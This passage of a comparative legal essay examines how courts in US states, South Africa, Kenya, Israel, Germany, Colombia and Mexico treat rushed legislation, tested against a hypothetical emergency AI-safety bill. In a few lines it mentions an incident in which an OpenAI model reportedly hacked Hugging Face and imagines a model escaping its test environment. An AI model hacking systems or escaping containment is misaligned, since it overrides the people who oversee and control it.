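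Nakayama based this on the purpose of the readings, which is to give members time to understand a bill and the public a chance to comment. Only two of the organizations that had testified on the prison bill came back to object after the switch, and she inferred that many of the others had not noticed it. People interested in hurricane shelters had no reason to follow a prison bill. The title, "Relating to Public Safety", would not have alerted them either, because legislators had used it for bills on fireworks, medical marijuana and falling rocks.

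The state also argued that the legislature must be able to respond quickly to sudden events, though it had told the trial judge that there was no urgency in this case. Nakayama replied that the reading requirement has no emergency exception and that legislators can hold a special session. Lawyers defending an emergency AI law could still find some help in a report she relied on, from Hawaii's 1950 constitutional convention, which recommended careful deliberation "except in time of war and equally urgent disaster or crisis".

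Chief Justice Mark Recktenwald (2021), dissenting with one other judge, pointed out that the constitution does not define a reading or limit how far a bill may change. It lets each house make its own rules, and both houses had followed them. His historical argument was also stronger. The 1950 report was defending legislatures in general, to explain why Hawaii should not let voters pass laws directly. In 1968, delegates to another convention discussed how a bill about elephants could come back covering "elephants, dogs, pigeons and what not". They required the legislature to print the final text 24 hours before the last vote, later extended to 48, but did not require the readings to start again.

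But Recktenwald's interpretation leaves the first two readings with little purpose. If a bill can keep its number and title while everything else changes, members can read one proposal twice and pass a different one, with only the printing rule as a safeguard. Nakayama's majority thought the printing rule was meant to add to the readings, and that seems right.

The court limited the ruling's effect in two ways. Challengers must prove a breach beyond a reasonable doubt, and the new rule covers only the hurricane act and laws passed after the decision. Other laws already passed by gut-and-replace are therefore safe, but a court could strike down a Hawaii AI law passed that way now.

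### Substitute texts in other states

Nakayama cited courts in several other states, including Alaska, Ohio and West Virginia, that also ask whether an amendment is germane. Under this test, a sponsor can usually replace every word of a bill if the new text serves the same general purpose.

In 2018, Kentucky's legislature put a long pension reform into a bill about sewer services and passed it within hours. The state's supreme court struck the law down because the earlier readings had given members no notice of the pension reform. Clerks had read only the bill's title, which still referred to sewers.

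Some state constitutions, including those of Pennsylvania and Michigan, bar legislators from amending a bill so as to change its original purpose. In 2018 Pennsylvania's supreme court used the state's three-readings rule to strike down a 2012 welfare law. Legislators had removed the bill's original contents before adding new ones, and the court held that amendments to an emptied bill cannot be germane. Tennessee's courts are more permissive and allow any amendment that fits the title. Even so, in 1970 they invalidated a law whose bill had consisted of only a title and number at its first two readings. A legislature in Pennsylvania or Tennessee that kept an empty bill titled "artificial intelligence" in reserve for an emergency would risk having the resulting law struck down.

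Such a rule achieves little if courts won't enforce it, as in Illinois. Nakayama listed the state among those that apply the germaneness test, citing a 1968 case. But under the state's 1970 constitution, the presiding officers certify that a bill met all procedural requirements, and the courts treat their signatures as conclusive. The Illinois Supreme Court has complained since the 1990s that legislators ignore the three-readings rule, and has said it might reconsider its deference to the signatures. In January 2023 the legislature turned an insurance bill into a ban on assault weapons and passed it in about two days. A state appeals court rejected a three-readings challenge to the ban because the officers had signed the bill. Opponents of Illinois's frontier AI law would face the same obstacle.

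### Single subjects and immediate effect

More than 40 states limit a bill to one subject, and most of them require the title to express it. Legislators break the rule when they combine unrelated measures, often to win votes for an unpopular one. A court can usually detect this from the finished law, so the enrolled-bill rule is less of an obstacle. But judges define subjects broadly. California's courts ask only whether the parts of a law are reasonably germane to one another or to a common purpose. The state's supreme court still found a breach in *Harbor v. Deukmejian* (1987), which involved a sprawling law whose supposed subject was "fiscal affairs".

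An AI law that regulates training runs, incident reports and fines will easily satisfy a single-subject rule. A fast bill is at risk when sponsors add proposals on other subjects, such as a tax credit for chip factories. New York applies its single-subject rule only to private and local bills, so the rule would not cover a general AI law there.

Some states also require a supermajority for a law to take effect quickly. California's constitution requires two-thirds of each house to approve an urgency law, which must include a statement of the facts that make it urgent. AB 2839 took effect immediately as an urgency law. Texas also requires two-thirds for immediate effect, and Illinois requires three-fifths for bills passed after 31 May. Falling short usually only delays when the law takes effect. California judges seldom question the legislature's reasons for urgency, but they can check the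 law's text for an urgency section.

### Time in print in California and New York

In 2016 California voters approved Proposition 54, which requires legislators to publish a bill's final text online for 72 hours before voting on it. A house can waive the wait only if the governor declares an emergency and states in writing that the waiver is necessary for that particular bill, and two-thirds of the house then agrees.

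A challenger could prove a breach from the dates on the legislature's website, but California's courts have followed an enrolled-bill rule since the 1860s. The challenger's best answer is the wording of Proposition 54, under which a bill that skips the 72 hours may not "ultimately become a statute". That phrase would mean very little if courts couldn't check for compliance. It is unclear whether a court would set aside such an old rule because of it.

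New York's constitution also gives members the final text three days before a vote, but the governor can waive the wait by sending a "message of necessity" certifying "the facts which in his or her opinion necessitate an immediate vote". In June 2000 the governor sent one with a bill restricting cigarette shipments. In it, the governor summarized the bill and wrote that a waiver was needed because the bill had not been on members' desks for three days. The Senate passed the bill the day it was printed, and the Assembly passed it the next day. Scott Maybee, who sold cigarettes, sued because the message contained no reason for hurrying.

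The plaintiff lost in the state's highest court. In *Maybee v State of New York*, Judge Robert Smith (2005) held that a governor's message is sufficient if it contains some factual statements, even if they only weakly support the need for speed. He reasoned that the text makes the governor's opinion decisive, and that legislators who find the reasons poor can refuse to vote. He also thought it would be draconian to throw out an important statute because the message was badly written.

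Chief Judge Judith Kaye agreed that Maybee should lose but thought the court's interpretation had made the constitutional requirement meaningless. New York had added the duty to state facts in 1938 because governors were signing printed forms. She quoted a delegate's complaint from 1915 that governors used these messages as "a dose of strychnine for legislation which was in its last gasps". In her view, the facts must at least concern timing, and none in this message did. She would have applied that rule only to future cases and left existing laws in place.

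Kaye's reading is closer to the text, which calls for facts that necessitate an immediate vote, and it would still have let governors judge how strong those facts were. Under Smith's reading, the waiver has become routine. The Empire Center's *No Need to Rush Now*, written around 2023, counted messages of necessity for at least eight of the previous ten state budgets. Galie and Bopst (2013), in *It Ain't Necessarily So*, quoted a newspaper account of state senators voting late at night to pass a complicated measure they "had barely read". The measure was New York's 2013 gun law, passed a month after the Sandy Hook school shooting.

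### How California's SB 53 passed

SB 53 was the first state law aimed at frontier AI safety. It requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents. Senator Scott Wiener introduced it on 7 January 2025, and Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 29 September.

The bill changed a lot after the Senate approved it 37 to 0 in May. In July, Bennett's *Analysis of SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) still described the bill's subject as foundation models, whistleblowers and CalCompute, a planned public computing cluster. The Assembly later added the main transparency duties. Legislators then narrowed the expanded bill, dropping independent audits and cutting the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. They made the final amendments on 5 September. Six days later, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) warned that some advocates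 might not have had time to update their positions.

The history in LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025) shows no obvious breach. The Assembly voted on 12 September, a week after the last amendments, and the Senate approved the Assembly's version the next day, so both houses waited well over the required 72 hours. Legislators suspended rules three times in the final week, but only internal ones.

SB 53 would be more vulnerable to challenge under Hawaii's constitution. As with the hurricane bill, the second chamber added the central provisions and the first chamber voted on them only once. But SB 53's subjects are much more closely related, since it protects employees who report dangerous AI and requires their employers to disclose the same dangers. A challenge under the single-subject rule would be slightly stronger, because the bill also covers a public computing cluster, which does not regulate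 developers. California's broad test would probably still allow this, since the cluster is meant to support safe AI research.

### New York's RAISE Act and its replacement

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, moved faster at the end. Senator Andrew Gounardes introduced it on 27 March 2025. According to PRIA's *New York S 6953* (2025), the final version is dated 9 June. On 12 June the bill left its Senate committee and passed both the Senate and the Assembly. Members therefore had the final text for three days, the constitutional minimum. If they had been a day short, a message of necessity from the governor would have allowed the vote.

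The more important changes came after the vote. Governor Kathy Hochul did not sign the bill until 19 December, and only on condition that legislators amend it. New Yorkers call these agreed changes "chapter amendments". The governor essentially agrees not to veto a bill if the legislature promptly revises it as requested (New York Law Journal, 2025). The New York Law Journal judged that the amended law went no further in substance than SB 53. The version passed in June would have banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with fines of up to $10 million for a first violation. The amended law has no such ban and limits those fines to $1 million.

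New York State Legislature's *A. 9449* repeals the whole article that the 2025 act had created and adds a new one. This is close to gut-and-replace, but the replacement was a separate bill with its own passage, so even under the Hawaii court's rule there would be no readings to restart. PRIA's *New York S 8828* records that the replacement was introduced on 8 January 2026, passed the Senate 58 to 1 on 28 January, passed the Assembly on 11 March and was signed on 27 March.

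The process is easier to criticize on grounds of legitimacy, because the governor and legislative leaders settled the main terms in private, and legislators then voted on a deal that the governor had already made a condition of signing. But a chapter amendment can also help in an emergency, because it lets a state enact a rough law and replace it within months through a slower process.

### The sample bill in three states

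Suppose each state's legislature takes up the sample bill in January 2027. The 40-page substitute, circulated the evening before the vote, still concerns AI training, so it is germane to the original bill.

| Question | California | New York | Hawaii |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is one evening long enough for the final text? | No, 72 hours | No, three days | No, 48 hours |
| Who can waive the wait? | The governor and two-thirds of the house, in a declared emergency | The governor | Nobody |
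| Must the readings restart? | Probably not | No | No, because the new text is germane |
| Does it break the single-subject rule? | No | The rule does not apply | No |
| Would a court act on the lack of time? | Uncertain, because of the enrolled-bill rule | Not if the governor sent a message | Probably yes |

New York's law would almost certainly survive. The governor could mention the AI incident in the message of necessity, which would satisfy Smith and probably Kaye, since a recent incident is a reason to act now.

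Sponsors would have the most trouble following the rules in California. At a regular session, the legislature must wait 30 days after a bill's introduction before acting on it, unless three-quarters of the house agrees to go ahead. Sponsors often avoid this wait by putting new text into an older bill. To waive the 72-hour notice period, the governor would have to treat the AI incident as an emergency, which the constitution defines as extreme peril from causes such as enemy attack, fire or earthquake. A cyberattack on hospitals might qualify, but a model that escaped its test environment and harmed nobody probably would not.

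A developer in California might do better to look for defects in the law's text, which courts can examine despite the enrolled-bill rule. Without a valid urgency section, a law passed in January 2027 would not take effect until January 2028, and a suspension order issued before then would have no legal basis. The state constitution also forbids urgency laws from creating an office or changing an office's duties. The sponsors would therefore have to give the suspension power to an existing regulator, and the developer could argue that this changes the regulator's duties.

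In Hawaii, the developer would have a strong case. The dates would prove the breach, and the court has said that laws violating the constitution's enactment rules are void. The legislature could have avoided the problem by waiting two days before the final votes. It could still fix the problem by passing the same 40 pages again with the full readings and 48 hours in print.

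## Duties to let the public take part

Hawaii's three-readings rule gives people time to comment on a bill but does not require legislators to hear anyone. A few constitutions do require legislators to hear the public. Under those constitutions, a developer could challenge the sample bill over its two-hour hearing and last-minute text. A US federal court would not consider those complaints, because the Supreme Court said in *Minnesota State Board for Community Colleges v. Knight* (1984) that the public has no general constitutional right to a hearing when government bodies decide policy.

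South Africa's 1996 constitution requires both houses of Parliament and all nine provincial legislatures to "facilitate public involvement" in their legislative work. Under apartheid, Parliament had made laws for a black majority that it did not consult. Kenya's 2010 constitution and Zimbabwe's 2013 constitution have similar clauses, but Zimbabwe's excuses Parliament from consulting people about a bill where that would be "inappropriate or impracticable". The South African and Kenyan clauses have no such exception, and neither specifies how much involvement is enough, so the courts have had to decide.

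### The *Doctors for Life* case

South Africa's Parliament has two houses, the directly elected National Assembly and the National Council of Provinces (NCOP), which represents the provinces. In the leading case, Doctors for Life International, a group that opposes abortion, complained that the NCOP had passed four health bills without involving the public. The bills let nurses perform abortions, regulated traditional healers, and dealt with sterilization and dental technicians. The NCOP had agreed that the bills on abortion and healers needed public hearings, and had left the provinces to hold them. Most provinces held none, partly because the NCOP's timetable gave them too little time.

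Doctors for Life International went straight to South Africa's Constitutional Court because only that court can decide whether Parliament has failed in a constitutional duty. Justice Sandile Ngcobo wrote the majority judgment in *Doctors for Life International v Speaker of the National Assembly and Others* (2006), and seven other judges joined him, according to the Mail & Guardian. He held that Parliament may choose how to involve the public, and that a court should ask only whether its choice was reasonable.

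Later judgments, including the Constitutional Court of South Africa's *Mogale and Others v Speaker of the National Assembly and Others* (2023), have repeated the factors he listed. Judges consider how important the law is and how heavily it will affect people. They allow for limits on time and money, though saving either does not by itself justify leaving people out. They also give weight to what Parliament thought appropriate, given the bill's content and urgency. Parliament must offer people a real opportunity to take part while legislators can still change their minds, and must help them use it, for example by announcing a hearing early enough.

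The court reached different results when it applied this test to the four bills. It struck down the acts on abortion and traditional healers and gave Parliament 18 months to pass them again. It upheld the act on dental technicians because the public had shown almost no interest in it. It refused to consider the sterilization act, which the president had not yet signed when the group sued.

Ngcobo accepted that an emergency might call for legislation on a short timetable, but Parliament had not shown that there was an emergency. Without one, he wrote, "the timetable must be subordinated to the rights guaranteed in the Constitution".

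Justices Zak Yacoob and Johann van der Westhuizen dissented. Yacoob did not think public involvement was one of the steps the constitution requires for a bill to become law. In his view, voters take part by electing representatives, and a statute should stand even if those representatives consulted badly. His argument from the text is serious, because the drafters put the duty to involve the public in a different place from the rules for passing bills. But on his reading, a house could ignore the duty without any legal consequence for its laws. The court has since moved firmly away from his view, and its two most important later rulings were unanimous.

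### A deadline that Parliament set for itself

The first of these, the Constitutional Court of South Africa's *Land Access Movement of South Africa* (2016), concerned a compressed timetable. South Africans whom earlier governments had driven off their land could claim it back, but only if they applied by the end of 1998. In 2014 Parliament passed an act reopening the process. The government expected about 397,000 valid new claims, and people still waiting on old claims feared that new claimants would seek the same land.

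The National Assembly had consulted widely. Its committee toured the country for three months and addressed about 14,000 people. The NCOP then received the bill on 26 February 2014 and passed it on 27 March. Under its timetable, the provinces had three to five days to announce their hearings, and eight days to hold them and tell their delegates what position to take. Nearly all the provinces gave the public seven days' notice or less, and Mpumalanga gave about two days. The Northern Cape, the largest province, advertised a single hearing in just one of its 27 municipalities, partly by loudhailer. Limpopo's legislature settled its position on the day written comments were due.

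The NCOP's only reason for hurrying was that Parliament's term was about to end and the bill would lapse. Justice Mbuyiseli Madlanga found that this did not make the bill urgent, since the next Parliament could have revived it. He wrote that a house setting a timetable must consider whether the urgency is real "and not merely assumed", how long the work will take, and how important the right at stake is. The court struck down the whole act. The National Assembly's careful work did not make up for the NCOP's failure, because each house has its own duty to involve the public.

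The US Congress may not have a duty to let the public take part. If it did, wanting to finish an AI bill before an election would be the same weak excuse for rushing. An incident like the one in July 2026, when an OpenAI model hacked Hugging Face, would be much stronger evidence of urgency. Even then, the government would have to explain why it could not wait another two weeks to act.

In *Mogale*, the court struck down an act because the public hearings on it were so bad. The act reorganized the powers of traditional leaders over millions of rural people. Parliament had no deadline and took more than three years over the bill, though the case is sometimes mistaken for one about haste. Officials often gave a day or two's notice of hearings, handed out copies of the bill in languages the audience could not read, and described it as if it affected only the Khoi-San peoples. Parliament's reports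 left out many of the criticisms people had made.

Justice Leona Theron's judgment in *Mogale* helps a government in one respect, because the court considers the process as a whole. She thought Parliament could not possibly comply if one flaw in one hearing could invalidate a law. But she also measured Parliament against its own guidelines, which call for invitations five weeks before a hearing and at least seven days' notice from provincial legislatures. A legislature that promises generous consultation in normal times therefore makes an emergency bill look worse by comparison. Parliament's lawyers also conceded that Parliament has to prove its process was reasonable.

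Theron also said the land case held that less than seven days' notice is unreasonable. Madlanga had been less absolute, criticizing such short notice for a complex bill that nobody had shown to be urgent. If courts treated seven days as a fixed minimum, few emergency laws could comply, which would be hard to reconcile with Ngcobo's flexible test.

### Changes made after the public has commented

*South African Veterinary Association v Speaker of the National Assembly* (2018) concerned a one-word addition to a medicines bill. After the public had commented on the bill, a committee added veterinarians to the professions that needed a license to dispense medicines. The Constitutional Court held that this was a material change on which vets should have had a say, and struck out the word.

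Kenyan courts faced the same problem on a much larger scale. The government published its finance bill on 28 April 2023, and the National Assembly advertised for comments on 7 and 8 May. The Assembly passed the bill on 23 June, and President William Ruto signed it three days later, according to the Kenyan Court of Appeal's decision in *National Assembly & another v Okoiti & 55 others* (2024). The act, most of which took effect on 1 July, included provisions that were not in the published bill.

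Eleven petitions followed. The High Court found the consultation adequate and said the Assembly could amend a bill after hearing from the public. On 31 July 2024, the Court of Appeal disagreed and struck down 21 sections for lack of fresh consultation. According to Afriwise's *Kenya*, the court reasoned that the added provisions had missed the first and second readings as well as the public's comments. The judges also held that Parliament must explain why it accepts or rejects what people propose. They then declared the entire act void, partly because of separate defects in the budget process.

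According to Clyde & Co's *Court of appeal in Kenya declares Finance Act 2023 unconstitutional* (2024), defenders of the act said that the Assembly could not reasonably go back to the public every time it amended a bill. Opponents answered that adding new provisions on the floor after the consultation defeated the purpose of consulting. Both arguments have some merit, because restarting the consultation for every amendment would give legislators a reason to ignore good suggestions, while never restarting it would let a government consult on a harmless draft and add the controversial parts later.

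Kenya's Supreme Court reversed the ruling on 29 October 2024 in *The Cabinet Secretary for the National Treasury and Planning & 4 Others* (2024). It found that two of the disputed sections were minor additions, 15 were substantive new ones, and the other four substantially changed provisions already in the bill. It held that even a new and substantive amendment needs no further consultation if Parliament makes it in response to the public's comments. The judges added that a second round of consultation on such changes would be unreasonable because a finance bill is time-sensitive. Parliament also need not give reasons for rejecting a proposal, though it must have a reasonable way of considering what people send in. The court upheld the act except for three sections that did not belong in a finance bill.

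This rule depends on where an amendment came from, which can be hard to establish. Thousands of people may comment on a finance bill, and a ministry that wants a new tax can often find a submission that asked for something similar. Without a duty to give reasons, Parliament does not have to identify the submission at the time. The Supreme Court partly recognized the problem when it recommended that Parliament publish every version of a bill at every stage, and it also asked Parliament to pass a law on how public participation should work.

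### Organized interests and emergencies

Critics worry that these duties mostly help people who are already organized. A large AI developer employs staff who follow bills and can reach a committee within a day, while a teachers' union or a group of worried parents might not learn of a hearing until it has ended.

Insiders can dominate public hearings, as happened in South Africa. At the Limpopo hearing on the land bill, ten of the 15 people who spoke were traditional leaders who supported it. In the process reviewed in *Mogale*, officials in Limpopo abandoned a meeting of at least 150 people because too few traditional leaders had come. In KwaZulu-Natal, officials told ordinary members of traditional communities that a hearing was not for them. The court counted this favoritism against Parliament, so the duty gives outsiders a remedy when insiders dominate a hearing. Short notice makes the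 imbalance worse. A land reform group in KwaZulu-Natal missed both of that province's hearings on the land bill because it heard about them too late.

Opponents of a law can also use the duty when they really object to its content. Doctors for Life opposed abortion, and the minister in *Mogale* argued that the applicants cared more about the act's content than about how Parliament had passed it. To discourage opportunists, the Constitutional Court normally hears only people who tried to comment on the bill and who sued promptly, though it excused a two-year delay in *Mogale*. Kenya's High Court warned in 2015 that it should not become "an alternative forum where losers in Parliamentary debates rush to assert revenge" (quoted in Bwire, Akech and Meroka-Mutua, *A Conceptual Framework for Assessing the Performance of Kenyan Courts*, 2022).

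That warning came in a case about an emergency law. After a series of attacks by the Islamist group al-Shabaab, Kenya's Parliament passed a long security act in under two weeks in December 2014. It did invite public comments, but only briefly. The High Court refused to strike down the act for inadequate public participation, though it struck down eight provisions for their content. The case is the best available evidence that a court applying such a duty can accept a law passed very quickly.

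Urgency can therefore reduce what a legislature has to do, but it rarely explains why a legislature did nothing. Theron pointed out that many of the failures in *Mogale*, such as describing the bill incorrectly or summarizing people's comments inaccurately, would have cost little or nothing to avoid. Even in an emergency, a committee with only three days can put the text online and read people's comments on it.

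In a more recent Kenyan case, a court intervened within about a week of a law's signing. In October 2025 Ruto signed amendments to the country's cybercrime act, including one that widened the offense of cyber-harassment. The singer and activist Reuben Kigame and the Kenya Human Rights Commission challenged the amendments, and a High Court judge suspended the new harassment provisions until a hearing. The challengers argued mainly that the vague wording threatened free speech. Because the order was temporary, it did not decide whether Parliament had consulted properly. But a temporary order within a week could matter more to a developer facing a 90-day suspension than a final judgment two years later.

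### The sample bill in South Africa and Kenya

If South Africa's Parliament passed the sample bill, the government would have to show that it needed to act in nine days, and general alarm about AI would not be enough. The government's case would be strong if the incident involved a model still in training and the next run was due to finish within two weeks, but weak if no developer in the country was training a comparable model.

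The two-hour hearing might survive a challenge. In the land case, the bill was the last of five at an overcrowded meeting in Mthatha, with less than two hours left. The court did not rule on complaints about the quality of hearings, so it has set no minimum length. Two hours could be reasonable if the committee announced the hearing widely, accepted written comments and heard from people outside the industry. The size of the group affected would support arguments on both sides, because the few companies that train frontier models are easy to consult, but the public has a large stake in whether the law works.

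The substitute text would be much harder to defend, because nobody outside the legislature could influence it. The ruling on veterinarians suggests that one material addition is enough for a breach. If the substitute only shortened the maximum suspension from 180 days to 90, a court might overlook the lack of consultation. If the suspension power or the fine first appeared the evening before the vote, a court would probably hold at least those parts invalid. Even an emergency probably wouldn't excuse the omission, because the sponsors could have published the text and taken comments for a day or two.

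In Kenya, the sponsors would try to show that the changes came from the hearing. They might manage this for a few provisions, but two hours of testimony is unlikely to account for 40 pages. The Supreme Court's reasoning does not cover amendments that the sponsors came up with themselves, although they could argue that an emergency bill is at least as time-sensitive as a finance bill. The regulator might also have to consult separately before making rules under the act, because Kenyan law requires consultation with those affected when such rules are likely to directly affect business, as the Supreme Court noted in *Eliud Karanja Matindi v National Assembly & 4 others* (2026).

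South Africa's Constitutional Court expects applicants to have asked for a hearing, so a developer that wanted to challenge the law there would have to ask for one before the vote. An email to the committee that evening, requesting time to respond to the new text, would probably be enough.

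## Courts that require time to deliberate

Courts in Israel, Colombia and Mexico have struck down laws because legislators had too little time to consider what they were voting on, and Germany's Constitutional Court postponed a vote for the same reason in 2023. These rulings come closest to treating haste itself as a reason to strike down a law.

Courts that require legislators to take time to deliberate are unusual. In a survey for Israel's parliament, Ben-Porat and Ben-David (2005), in *Judicial Review of the Lawmaking Process*, found that courts in Belgium, Finland and Britain could not review how parliament had passed a law. Austria's Constitutional Court could, but only for breaches of the constitution's own rules. In most countries, judges did not ask whether legislators had debated a bill properly.

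### Israel's principle of participation

Israel's parliament, the Knesset, has one chamber. It passes a government bill in three readings, with committee work after the first. The Knesset's own rules set a few waiting periods between these stages, and one of its committees can waive them.

In 1985, during an economic crisis, the Israeli government put its emergency measures into a single package called an Arrangements Law. After the crisis, later governments passed a similar package with the budget each year and used it for reforms that would have struggled to pass alone.

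An Israeli legislative package of 2003 reorganized the boards that regulated farming, and farmers' organizations sued. The government had submitted about 170 pages on the day of the first reading. The Knesset's legal adviser had told members that the farming chapter should go to a different committee, which could consider it separately. Instead, the Finance Committee handled every subject in the bill and gave the farming chapter less than one full session. It then voted on the whole package in a sitting that ran from 11 in the morning until 6:30 the next day. The final votes in the full Knesset also went on through the night. The whole process took about a month, whereas one of the laws the package amended had taken five years and 32 committee meetings.

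Israel's Supreme Court, sitting as the High Court of Justice, decided *Israel Poultry Farmers Association v. Government of Israel*, usually called *Poultry Growers*, in 2004. Justice Dorit Beinisch held that judges may intervene only if a defect "goes to the heart of the process", which she defined as a severe and substantial violation of a basic principle of lawmaking. She named four such principles: majority rule, one vote per member, public proceedings, and every member's right to participate.

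In her view, participation requires that members have a practical possibility of knowing what they are voting on and of forming a position. She imagined a bill written in a foreign language that members had no way of understanding. They could all attend and vote, but their right to vote would be meaningless.

Beinisch then set the threshold so high that the farmers lost. She accepted that the procedure made thorough debate very difficult and impaired members' ability to form a considered opinion, but she required a challenger to show that members had been denied any practical possibility of forming a position. She found it hard to imagine such a case. She also declined to require "legislative due process", meaning a minimum of evidence and debate before a vote.

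### The apartment tax ruling

The court found such a case 13 years later. The Arrangements Law for 2017 and 2018 included a tax on people who owned three or more apartments. The government published the proposal on 2 August 2016 and submitted the bill to the Knesset on 31 October. The Finance Committee discussed the tax for two and a half hours on 21 November.

The committee's second and last session on the tax began on 15 December and lasted about eight hours. Members received the revised draft only when the debate opened. After long days on other parts of the package, they had to listen to the new provisions, understand them and respond in the middle of the night, while being told to hurry. Members from across the political spectrum objected, as did the committee's legal adviser. Some members asked for another session the next day.

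The committee approved the tax on Friday morning. On Sunday its chair, Moshe Gafni, refused the Knesset Speaker's request to hold the vote again, according to *Opposition to petition High Court over vote on third apartment tax* (Harkov and Zeff, 2016). The Knesset's chief legal adviser had warned in writing that the defect went to the heart of the process. At a hearing the following May, the Knesset admitted that the fast passage was problematic, according to *Naor* (Harkov, 2017).

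In the High Court of Justice's *Quintinsky v. Knesset* (2017), four of five justices struck down the tax. Justice Noam Sohlberg assumed that members had known what they were voting on. He thought the *Poultry Growers* test put too much weight on that knowledge. Members must also be able to process the information independently and reach an informed position, even if only in a very limited way. He suggested several questions for judges to consider together:

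- How long was the debate, given the bill's length, complexity and effects?
- Did members discuss a complex bill separately from other business, and in the right committee?
- Did the debate affect the text?
- What factual material came with the bill?
- How much time did members have between receiving the main provisions and debating them?

No single feature of the apartment tax debate would have been enough to invalidate the law. Sohlberg relied on the combination of a complex tax, a new draft, a late hour and constant pressure to finish. He also made clear that members need only have a fair opportunity to deliberate, and the law stands even if they don't use it. For the same reason, it did not matter that opposition members had walked out of the committee's debate.

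The Knesset had broken none of its formal rules. *In Wake of Controversial Enactment Process of Trump's Tax Bill* (Bar-Siman-Tov, 2017) describes the law as the first in Israel to be struck down because of how the Knesset passed it. Bar-Siman-Tov knew of no earlier case in any country in which a court had struck down a law solely because legislators lacked a proper chance to deliberate.

Justice Meni Mazuz dissented, noting that nearly five months had passed between the tax's publication and the final vote. Officials had consulted committee members, the bar association and the accountants' institute between the two committee sessions, and most of the later changes responded to members' requests. He called the process nothing to be proud of, but he did not think members had been denied any practical possibility of forming a position. In his view, the majority was now judging the quality of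 debates instead of protecting the right to take part. He also noted that the court had rejected earlier challenges to laws with worse defects, including the challenge in *Poultry Growers*.

That comparison is hard to answer. If the Knesset could lawfully pass 170 pages on many subjects in a month, one tax with two committee sessions should have survived the same test. The majority had clearly lowered the threshold for striking down a law, though Sohlberg described this as refining the old rule. But a lot of Mazuz's five months went to earlier drafts. The Jerusalem Post's *Your taxes Supreme Court defeats home tax* noted that nobody consulted the public or professional bodies on the amended text. The government argued that it needed the tax quickly to slow the rise in home prices, but Gafni could have given members another day with almost no effect on that goal.

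Israel's Supreme Court does not routinely strike down laws for being rushed. In January 2024 it struck down a constitutional amendment that had stopped judges from reviewing government decisions for reasonableness. The petitioners had also challenged the amendment's hurried passage, but the majority based its ruling on the amendment's content.

### Germany's heating law

In 2023 Germany's coalition government introduced a bill to make new heating systems run mainly on renewable energy, though its own parties were still arguing about it. On 30 June the parties sent members of the Bundestag, the lower house, more than 100 pages of changes and scheduled the final readings for the following week, the last before the summer recess.

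Thomas Heilmann, an opposition member, asked the Constitutional Court to intervene. According to the Bundesrat (2023), he complained that the government had introduced an outdated draft and that the final readings came too soon. He argued that this violated his constitutional right to take an equal part in the Bundestag's decisions.

A full judgment would have come long after the vote, so Heilmann also asked for a temporary order. German judges deciding such a request first check whether the main claim is inadmissible or obviously unfounded. If it is neither, they do not try to predict who will win. They compare the harm from two possible mistakes:

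- The court refuses the order, and the member later wins the main case.
- The court grants the order, and the member later loses.

If the court wrongly let the vote go ahead, no later judgment could give Heilmann back the chance to deliberate. If it wrongly delayed the vote, it would interfere with the Bundestag's control of its own timetable, but members could still pass the law before it was due to take effect in January 2024. On 5 July, by five votes to two, the judges barred the final readings that week. Clean Energy Wire's *Germany's top court blocks rapid passage controversial heating law through parliament* reported that the court had not decided whether Heilmann's rights had been curtailed. The Bundestag passed the law in September, almost unchanged.

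In March 2025, Germany's Federal Constitutional Court (Bundesverfassungsgericht, 2025) corrected applicants who thought it had conceded a violation when it refused an order. The judges had only assumed a violation for the sake of the comparison.

That dispute concerned special sessions of the outgoing Bundestag, which met after an election to amend the constitution's limits on borrowing. In a related application, a member without a party group relied on the heating order, but the Bundesverfassungsgericht (2025) refused to intervene. A newly elected Bundestag was about to replace the old one, so an order could have left the outgoing members no chance to decide at all. Wrongly granting the order and wrongly refusing it would both have been irreversible, and the applicant could not show that refusing it would be worse.

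The court decided Heilmann's main case on 23 July 2026. It dismissed his claim despite his success three years earlier, n-tv's *Verfassungsklage wegen Beratungszeit für Heizungsgesetz gescheitert* (2026) reported. The judges accepted that members had been under great time pressure but found no violation of their rights, according to Stuttgarter Zeitung's *Verfassungsgericht* (2026). The decision was unanimous and set no specific time limits, Melcher and Krefting reported in *Heizungsgesetz-Urteil* (2026). Rath complained in *Urteil zum Heizungsgesetz* (2026) that the court had failed to meet expectations it had created itself.

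By then the Bundestag had hurried through a replacement for the same law. According to the Bundesrat (2026), the opposition party Die Linke objected that the final readings, scheduled for the last week before the 2026 summer recess, came at short notice and without information members needed. The court rejected the party's urgent application, according to *Building Modernization Act*, an industry press release from Die Gas- und Wasserstoffwirtschaft. The Bundestag passed the replacement on 10 July, and the Bundesrat, which represents the German states, let it through the same day.

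Although members of the German parliament can still ask for a temporary order, the 2023 order is now a weak precedent. It shows that a court may pause a vote when delay would do little harm, but it is no longer evidence that a week is too little time to consider a hundred pages of legislation.

### Unseen texts in Colombia and Mexico

Colombia's Constitutional Court has a stronger legal basis for intervening because the constitution requires Congress to publish a bill and debate it four times, once in committee and once in the full chamber of each house. Any citizen can challenge a law for a procedural defect within a year of its publication.

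In December 2018 the Colombian Senate approved a long tax bill, known as the financing law. The House of Representatives adopted the Senate's version the next day, so the two houses did not have to reconcile different texts. But nobody had published that version, handed it out or read it aloud in the House before the vote. In October 2019 the Constitutional Court struck down the law because representatives could not have debated a text they had not seen. The court delayed the effect of its ruling until the end of the year.

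A pension reform raised a slightly different problem. In June 2024, near the end of the session, the House again adopted the Senate's entire version to save time. The court held in June 2025 that the House had skipped the required debate, and sent the reform back for a new debate and vote. Adopting another chamber's text can be legitimate, but members still have to discuss it.

Mexico's lawmakers moved the fastest in these cases. On 6 December 2022 the lower house rejected President López Obrador's constitutional amendment on elections. That night his allies introduced replacement bills, declared them urgent, skipped the committee stage and passed them within hours. The Supreme Court struck down the resulting laws in two rulings in May and June 2023, each by nine votes to two. It found that the majority had given no adequate reason for the urgency and that members had been unable to learn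 what the bills contained. Mexico has since replaced most of the court's judges through elections, under a reform López Obrador championed, so the current court may be less willing to intervene.

### The argument for due process of lawmaking

The idea behind these rulings predates them all. In 1976 the American legal scholar Hans Linde, who soon afterward joined Oregon's supreme court, argued in the article *Due Process of Lawmaking* that judges should more seriously enforce the rules for making laws, because legislators have a duty to follow them. He thought judges spent too much effort asking whether a law is a rational way to reach its goal, since legislators have no general duty to be rational.

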